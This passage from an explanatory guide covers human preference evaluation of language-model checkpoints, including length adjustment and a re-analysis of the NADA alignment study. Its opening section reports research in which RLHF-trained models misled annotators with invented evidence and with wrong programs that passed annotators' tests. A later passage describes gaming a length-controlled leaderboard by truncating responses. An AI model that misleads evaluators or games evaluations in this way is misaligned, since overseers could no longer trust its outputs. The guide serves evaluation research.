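The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with Python experience for the second, and paid them more for correct judgments. Annotators didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task had 250 questions, and no annotator saw the same question twice. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes.

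| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that annotators approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

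Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point drop in correctness for the model trained on Arena votes. The last column covers only questions that both checkpoints got wrong, so the later checkpoint can't have gained there by being right more often.

Carelessness alone does not explain the annotators' errors on the RLHF model's outputs. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On the programming task, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the RLHF model's programs, compared with 540 on the earlier version's. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of individual annotators, depending on the case. On the reading task, the RLHF model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. On the programming task, its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some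 passed all the tests that annotators wrote.

The time limit on the reading task gave annotators far less time than they needed to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. They therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and the results don't show how well they would have done with time to read everything. They also judged whether a single answer was correct, rather than which of two answers they preferred. Still, someone comparing two chatbot responses often has even less time and no passage to check.

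The most serious criticism concerns the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and say that major bugs made the RLHF setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

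If they are right, the table still shows how people judged these checkpoints, but it is poor evidence of what a normal RLHF stage does. Even without any bugs, the programming experiment needs particular care because few developers would train a coding model that way. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward matched human judgments fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between two people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled annotators far less.

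### More time, better tools and separate checks

Giving annotators more time helps only if they could find the errors when they aren't in a hurry. This is probably true for the reading task, because the people who set the correct answers for QuALITY had no time limit. More time wouldn't help an annotator who lacks the expertise to recognise the error.

Tools help annotators only if they use them on the difficult cases. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that annotators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, without large or complicated inputs. The APPS benchmark has about 34 tests per problem, written by people with no time limit. A developer with a similar set of tests could run it on every program and show annotators the results, so that they judge only qualities such as readability.

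For factual questions, the developer can have people other than the preference annotators check correctness. Adding a question about facts to the preference form isn't enough, because an annotator's general impression of a response affects the answer. Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers some responses to the wrong prompt, and the workers rated these as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. To reduce this effect, the developer could list each response's claims in neutral language and give the checkers reliable sources. The checkers would then be less exposed to a confident tone, but they would miss errors of omission.

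The two sets of judgments are most useful together. Suppose the later checkpoint wins 60 percent of all comparisons, 55 percent of those in which both responses are correct, and 75 percent of those in which both are wrong. Much of its lead then comes from wrong answers that people find more appealing, though the overall figure alone would look like a moderate improvement.

### Adjusting for length and style

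The simplest way to control length is to ask both checkpoints for responses of a set length, such as 150 words. This assumes that both follow the instruction equally well and that their performance at that length represents normal use. A hard token limit can't replace the instruction because it cuts off longer answers.

Developers can also leave the responses unedited and keep only pairs in which the two are similar in length. This assumes that the prompts they keep are typical of the full set, which they may not be. A checkpoint that usually writes long answers may write short ones mainly when a question is easy or when it refuses to help.

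A third method uses all the pairs. It calculates stage B's win rate separately for pairs where its response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, then averages the two rates equally. Suppose stage B's response is longer in 150 of 200 comparisons and wins 105 of them, or 70 percent. In the other 50, its response is shorter and wins 20, or 40 percent. The raw win rate is 125 out of 200, or 62.5 percent, while the length-balanced win rate is 55 percent. This method needs enough pairs in both groups, and in this example the result depends heavily on the smaller one.

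Regression generalises the idea by estimating how much a difference in length changes the odds of winning. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit the following model to the verdicts of a GPT-4 judge:

$$\Pr[m \succ b \mid x] = \sigma\!\left((\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\delta_x\right)$$

Here m is the model under test, b is the baseline, x is the prompt, and σ again turns the sum into a probability. The first term measures the general difference between the models. In the second, ℓ is the length of each response, s is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so extra words make little difference once one response is much longer than the other. The third term accounts for the difficulty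 of each prompt, δ. After fitting the model, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts. This estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were the same length.

With the original scoring, GPT-4 Preview's win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9 percent when prompted to be concise to 64.3 percent when prompted to give as much detail as possible. After the adjustment, it ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The adjustment also raised the leaderboard's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, although Arena's voters favour length too.

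Arena's style control adds similar terms to the Bradley–Terry model for human votes:

$$\Pr[i \succ j] = \sigma\!\left((\beta_i-\beta_j) + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,i}-f_{k,j}}{f_{k,i}+f_{k,j}}$$

Each f is a feature such as the number of tokens or headings in a response, γ is its effect on votes, and β is a model's adjusted score. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so the gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than the gap between 500 and 520.

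A developer with two checkpoints can use a smaller version, with one term for the later stage and one for relative length. If we record only which response is longer in the 200 comparisons above, this version gives an adjusted win rate of 55.5 percent, close to the balanced average.

All such regressions assume that the formula describes the effect of length correctly. Arena's version assumes that length has the same effect for every prompt, although people may want a detailed travel plan and a short factual answer. The checkpoints' response lengths also need to overlap. If stage B's responses are always twice as long as stage A's, no comparisons are at equal length, so the adjusted figure is an extrapolation.

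People can also exploit an adjustment for length. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses down to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the failures to length. The adjustment raised the model's win rate from 3.7 percent to 25.9 percent, or to 12.2 percent with a safeguard the researchers added. The same thing could happen by accident if one checkpoint gives short, useless refusals.

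### When length is part of the improvement

A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes something useful that the shorter one leaves out. If a user asks how to change a tyre and only stage B's answer mentions the jack, that step makes B's answer both longer and more useful. Adjusting for length would remove some of B's real advantage. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of reasoning questions, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

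*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which two methods of reducing length bias made reward models less accurate at predicting preferences. Both methods also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favoured the longer response. The paper itself argues that correcting one bias during training can redirect the pressure towards others. Developers who train with a length correction should therefore still compare formatting and tone between checkpoints.

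Lambert goes further and argues that style is a large part of what makes a model valuable. He cites Starling Beta, whose preference training lengthened its responses and moved it up ten places on Arena, and says the added length helped people. The length may have helped, but the higher rank can't show that, because Arena's voters could have been rewarding length itself. He also quotes the developers of an early Qwen model, who found that DPO improved human preference but lowered benchmark scores.

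A more direct test is to shorten stage B's answers to the length of stage A's, keep the facts the same, and have new annotators compare them. If B still wins by as much, length wasn't the reason. The editor has to avoid removing anything useful, which is difficult when the extra words contain extra information. It also helps to include some pairs in which the better response is known. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 66.9 percent of the time. A developer could create similar pairs and make the better response the shorter one in half of them.

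Without such an experiment, the developer should publish both win rates, because they answer different questions. The raw figure estimates which checkpoint's responses people would choose as the models actually write them. The adjusted figure estimates which they would choose at equal length, if the assumptions hold. For the earlier example, a useful report would be:

| Measure | Stage B's result | 95% interval |
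|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate, 200 decisive comparisons | 62.5% | 56% to 69% |
| Win rate adjusted to equal length | 55.5% | 47% to 63% |
| Comparisons in which B's response was longer | 75% | 69% to 81% |

These intervals assume one independent judgment per prompt. People clearly preferred stage B's responses, but the data don't show that they would still prefer them if both stages' responses were the same length. The developer should split the results by type of prompt and read some of the longer responses. If B's extra words mostly supply missing steps, the raw win rate is the fairer measure. If they mostly repeat the question and add a summary, the developer can try training B to write less and run the comparison again.

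## One published comparison examined from design to verdict

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small set of expert-written data could teach a language model to follow a normative framework grounded in Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Their paper, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, reports results by annotator and by prompt source, so readers can check the conclusions against the counts.

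Seven scholars in three teams spent about a year building the data, called NADA (Normative Alignment Data). They looked for prompts on which at least one of three language models gave an unacceptable response, then wrote, edited or selected a better response. This produced 2,782 examples for SFT. Pairing acceptable responses with rejected ones produced 5,386 preference pairs for DPO. In 91 percent of those pairs, the preferred response was an expert's, so the preference data mostly reused the curated answers and paired them with worse ones.

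### Three models that all went through DPO

The researchers started from a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and ran the same two-stage pipeline three times, changing only the data:

| Model | SFT data | DPO data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | Original |
| SFT-Only | Original + NADA | Original |
| SFT+DPO | Original + NADA | Original + NADA |

The name "SFT-Only" is misleading, because that model also went through DPO, with the original preference data. The study is therefore an ablation of training data. If SFT+DPO beats SFT-Only, the NADA preference pairs helped, but the study can't show whether DPO improves an SFT checkpoint, because it doesn't compare checkpoints from before and after DPO.

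The comparison does not include a fourth combination, the original SFT data with the NADA preference pairs. Testing it would show whether the pairs help more when the model hasn't already learned the experts' answers during SFT.

The Baseline was probably already trained on some culturally specific data. Its pipeline comes from *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a group of Arabic AI models, and included culturally aligned examples in SFT and culturally misaligned responses as the rejected responses in DPO. NADA supplied only about 0.1 percent of the SFT examples and 3 percent of the preference pairs used to train the new models, so a large difference from the Baseline would be impressive.

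### The test and its results

Each team's leader wrote 50 new prompts after the training data was complete. They did not pick prompts that a model had failed, which avoids the bias of testing a new model on an old model's mistakes. Six of the 150 prompts were close paraphrases of training prompts. The researchers calculate that removing these six would lower a NADA-trained model's win rate by at most two percentage points.

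The same three leaders then judged all 150 pairs of responses in each of the three comparisons. They saw the responses in random order without model names, and chose A, B, "tie" for two good responses, or "both fail". Under their instructions, factual correctness came first and consistency with the framework second, and invented quotations and citations counted as especially severe errors.

| Comparison | Leading model's wins | Other model's wins | Ties | Both fail | Leading model's share of decisive judgments | Fleiss' kappa |
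|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-Only against Baseline | 231 (51.3%) | 65 (14.4%) | 89 (19.8%) | 65 (14.4%) | 78.0% | 0.183 |
| SFT+DPO against Baseline | 205 (45.8%) | 57 (12.7%) | 102 (22.8%) | 84 (18.8%) | 78.2% | 0.151 |
| SFT+DPO against SFT-Only | 126 (28.0%) | 94 (20.9%) | 164 (36.4%) | 66 (14.7%) | 57.3% | 0.036 |

The published percentages yield these counts, and the annotators' separate results add up to the same totals. The comparison of SFT+DPO with the Baseline has 448 judgments instead of 450.

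For the significance tests, Sencar and colleagues reduced each prompt to its majority verdict and counted only the prompts with a winner. Both NADA-trained models beat the Baseline with p-values below 0.001. SFT+DPO's lead over SFT-Only had a p-value of 0.166, and the researchers call it "directional but statistically inconclusive".

### Does SFT+DPO do worse or better than SFT-Only?

SFT+DPO won a smaller share of its comparisons with the Baseline than SFT-Only did, but it led when annotators compared the two directly. The win rates include ties and "both fail" verdicts in the denominator, and SFT+DPO had more of both. When annotators picked a winner, SFT-Only beat the Baseline in 231 of 296 comparisons and SFT+DPO did in 205 of 262, or 78 percent for each.

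Under the Bradley–Terry model, those two results predict an almost even split between SFT-Only and SFT+DPO. Even if every judgment were independent, sampling error alone could produce anything from about 40 to 60 percent. The observed 57 percent is within that range, so the three results are compatible.

The extra "both fail" verdicts could still be a warning. They came from the leaders of Teams 2 and 3, who gave this verdict to 37 pairs of SFT+DPO and Baseline responses. When the same annotators compared SFT-Only with the Baseline on these prompts, they chose SFT-Only on 16 of them. The researchers conclude that the new preference data made the model worse on some prompts.

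The 16 cases support this, but the other 21 do not. On three of the 21, the annotator said "both fail" again. On the other 18, the annotator had chosen a tie or the Baseline. The Baseline's response was presumably the same in both comparisons, so the annotator seems to have found it inadequate once and adequate once. The same two leaders also gave 17 "both fail" verdicts to SFT-Only and the Baseline, and only three of those recurred with SFT+DPO.

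A pairwise verdict is a poor way to count failures because it records one model's failure only if the other model also fails. Judging each response separately would have shown directly whether SFT+DPO failed more often than SFT-Only.

### How much did the annotators agree?

All three kappa values are low, and the value for SFT-Only against SFT+DPO is close to zero. That value implies that two annotators gave the same verdict on about 30 percent of prompts, compared with the 28 percent expected by chance. On 38 of the 150 prompts, the three annotators gave three different verdicts.

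Different thresholds for "both fail" explain part of this. In the comparison of SFT-Only with the Baseline, Team 1's leader chose "both fail" on 32 percent of prompts, while the other two did so on 6 and 5 percent. In the comparison of SFT-Only with SFT+DPO, Team 1's leader chose it 44 times and Team 2's leader once. Given how often each used the four options, these two could have agreed on at most 59 percent of the prompts, no matter how similar their views of the individual responses were.

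For comparison, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. The paper's figures imply chance agreement of about 50 percent, as in a choice between two options. NADA's annotators had four options, which gave them more ways to disagree, and one of their comparisons was between two closely related models, which left fewer clear differences to agree on.

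Sencar and colleagues reply that agreement on individual prompts is different from agreement on which model is better overall. The data support them for the comparisons with the Baseline. SFT-Only won 83, 81 and 73 percent of the decisive judgments by the leaders of Teams 1, 2 and 3, so Team 1's leader, the strictest annotator, favoured it most. The researchers also say that all three annotators favoured the same model in every comparison, which isn't quite true. Team 1's leader preferred SFT-Only to SFT+DPO by 16 to 15, while the other two preferred SFT+DPO by 56 to 36 and 55 to 42.

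### Annotators with a stake in the result

The annotators had helped define the framework, led the teams that wrote the training data, and written the test prompts. They were likely to approve of responses that resembled their own work. The researchers chose them because they knew the framework best. Each person judged everyone's prompts, to limit any bias towards their own.

This table shows how many times each annotator preferred SFT-Only and the Baseline, in that order, on each set of 50 prompts:

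| Author of the prompts | Judged by Team 1's leader | Judged by Team 2's leader | Judged by Team 3's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's leader | 32–1 | 47–3 | 41–6 |
| Team 2's leader | 9–5 | 22–9 | 19–17 |
| Team 3's leader | 12–5 | 18–9 | 31–10 |

SFT-Only leads in all nine cells, and SFT+DPO leads the Baseline in all nine cells of the equivalent table. No single annotator or set of prompts accounts for the direction of the result.

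The researchers compared each annotator's verdicts on their own prompts with their verdicts on other people's. The differences were significant, but annotators did not consistently favour the NADA-trained models on their own prompts. That comparison mixes the annotator's habits with the difficulty of the prompts. Adding up the table's results across annotators removes the problem, because every annotator has one set of their own prompts and every set has one author. SFT-Only won 81 percent of decisive judgments when annotators judged their own prompts and 76 percent when they judged other people's. For SFT+DPO against the Baseline, the figures were 77 and 79 percent. Having written the prompt therefore seems to have made little difference to the verdicts.

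This doesn't rule out a preference that all three annotators share. They reviewed one another's data during the project, and none of them could judge the responses as an outsider.

The choice of prompts had a much larger effect on the size of the lead. SFT-Only won 80 percent of all judgments on Team 1's prompts, 41 percent on Team 3's and 33 percent on Team 2's. Favouritism by Team 1's leader can't explain this, since the other two annotators chose SFT-Only even more often on those prompts. The training data is a more likely reason. Team 1 contributed almost half of the SFT examples and wrote nearly all of its responses by hand, while Team 2 took 47 percent of its responses directly from language models. The models may therefore have had more to learn on Team 1's topics.

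The overall win rate of 51.3 percent depends on giving each team a third of the prompts. Without Team 1's prompts, SFT-Only would have had a smaller but still clear lead over the Baseline of 37 to 18 percent, winning 67 percent of decisive judgments.

### Length, and what it may have revealed

Responses averaged 340 words for SFT-Only, 335 for SFT+DPO and 152 for the Baseline. The paper describes the NADA-trained models' responses as about 2.7 times as long as the Baseline's, but its averages give a ratio of 2.2. Longer responses won more often, with a correlation between length difference and outcome of 0.355 for SFT-Only against the Baseline and 0.245 for SFT+DPO.

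Sencar and colleagues reply that the framework calls for context and a fair account of scholarly disagreement, which take more words. They also instructed annotators to value completeness. The extra length may therefore be part of the intended improvement, though the researchers accept that they can't rule out a preference for length itself. A correlation of 0.355 means differences in length account for about 13 percent of the variation in which response won. Other qualities could explain much of the rest, but we can't infer from the correlation what SFT-Only's win rate would be at equal length.

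The researchers also say that length can't explain SFT+DPO's lead over SFT-Only, because their average response lengths are nearly identical. The medians are further apart, at 289 words for SFT+DPO and 260 for SFT-Only. A few very long responses, one of them 2,188 words, raise SFT-Only's average. SFT+DPO may therefore have written the longer response on most prompts, but checking this would require the lengths of both responses to each prompt.

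Length can also weaken the blinding. The instructions named the three systems and explained that each file contained one comparison. In comparisons with the Baseline, an annotator who guessed that the longer response came from the NADA-trained model would have been right on 79 percent of prompts for SFT-Only and 89 percent for SFT+DPO. The annotators had also spent a year writing and reviewing responses in the style those models learned.

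Indirect evidence from model judges suggests that hiding names may not be enough to prevent bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models ranked medical answers, including some they had written. They favoured their own answers even when names were hidden, and showing the names slightly weakened this bias. The paper suggests that the judges were reacting to style, formatting or ways of reasoning. It is unknown whether NADA's annotators did the same, but the researchers could have asked them to guess which model wrote each response.

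### Which conclusions stand

Adding the NADA examples to SFT produced responses that the three experts clearly preferred. The result holds for each annotator and each source of prompts, and the few rephrased training prompts can't explain it. Scores on standard Arabic and English benchmarks hardly changed, so the additions did little harm elsewhere. On one test of Islamic knowledge, the Baseline scored 74.2 percent and both new models scored 74.0, so the experts were probably responding more to how the models handled questions than to new factual knowledge.

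Better adherence to the framework is a plausible reason for the preference, but the study can't separate its effect from those of length and the annotators' familiarity with the style. The results also don't show what Muslim users in general would prefer, and Sencar and colleagues say the data do not represent the distribution of those users' opinions.

The effect of the NADA preference data remains unclear. The one-sided p-value of 0.166 becomes about 0.33 in a two-sided test, which is more suitable because the researchers suspected the data caused new failures. However, the majority-vote test discards much of the evidence when annotators disagree this often. Treating all 220 decisive judgments as independent would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, which is too low. Resampling whole prompts would give a fairer answer for these three annotators, and the researchers plan to release the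 judgments needed to do it.

The comparison was also too small to detect a lead of this size reliably. By the rule of thumb in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, detecting a true win rate of 57.3 percent with 90 percent power takes about 500 independent decisive judgments, more than twice as many as the study collected.

### A better use of 1,350 judgments

The original design called for 1,350 judgments, a third for each comparison. It spent 900 of them on the two comparisons with the Baseline, where the difference was large, and only 450 on the harder comparison between the two new models. The same number could be divided like this:

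| Comparison | Judgments | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-Only against SFT+DPO, on 400 prompts | 800 | Whether the NADA preference data helped |
| SFT-Only against Baseline, on 100 of the original prompts | 200 | Whether outside experts share the leaders' preference |
| The same models and prompts, with both models asked for about 200 words | 200 | Whether the lead survives at similar length |
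| Repeated pairs, shown to the same annotator at least a week later | 150 | How consistent each annotator is |

Fifteen scholars from outside the project could judge 90 pairs each. They would need the written framework, but they wouldn't be judging imitations of their own work. The team leaders' verdicts on the original pairs already exist, so the researchers could compare the two groups without paying the leaders again. All the comparisons should appear in one random order.

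Two annotators would judge each prompt. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting one judgment per document gave more stable rankings of translation systems, while *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible. With a kappa as low as 0.036, using two annotators loses little precision and avoids having to find another 400 prompts. The 250 new prompts could come partly from outside experts and partly from real user questions.

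Annotators would choose the better response or declare a tie, then say whether each response was adequate. The adequacy judgments replace "both fail" and show which model failed. The two steps take a little longer than a single verdict but much less time than a full checklist. In a study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers took less than half as long to choose between two legal documents as to score them against detailed criteria, and their choices matched the intended order of quality better.

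Strict and lenient annotators would still differ on what counts as adequate. A practice session can narrow the gap. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gave its participants five practice questions with example answers that already had scores from 1 to 5. The analysis can also adjust for strictness, using a model described in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026). For yes/no answers, it simplifies to

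$$\log\frac{P(\text{adequate})}{P(\text{inadequate})} = \theta - \delta - \alpha$$

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the prompt's difficulty and α is the annotator's severity. An annotator as strict as Team 1's leader would have a high α, so the model would expect more "inadequate" verdicts from that person and wouldn't hold them against whichever language model they happened to judge.

The researchers should also repeat the DPO stage with several random seeds for each recipe and divide the 800 judgments among the resulting models. Otherwise, the result of a lucky training run could be mistaken for an effect of the data. SFT-Only and SFT+DPO use the same SFT data, so they can share one SFT checkpoint, and only the shorter DPO stage needs repeating. This would take more computing time but no extra judgments.

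If raters again pick a winner in about half of their judgments, 800 judgments will yield roughly 390 decisive ones. That is just enough for 80 percent power if the true win rate is 57 percent. If it is only 55 percent, the researchers would need about twice as many. They should therefore decide beforehand how small an improvement would still justify collecting the preference data.
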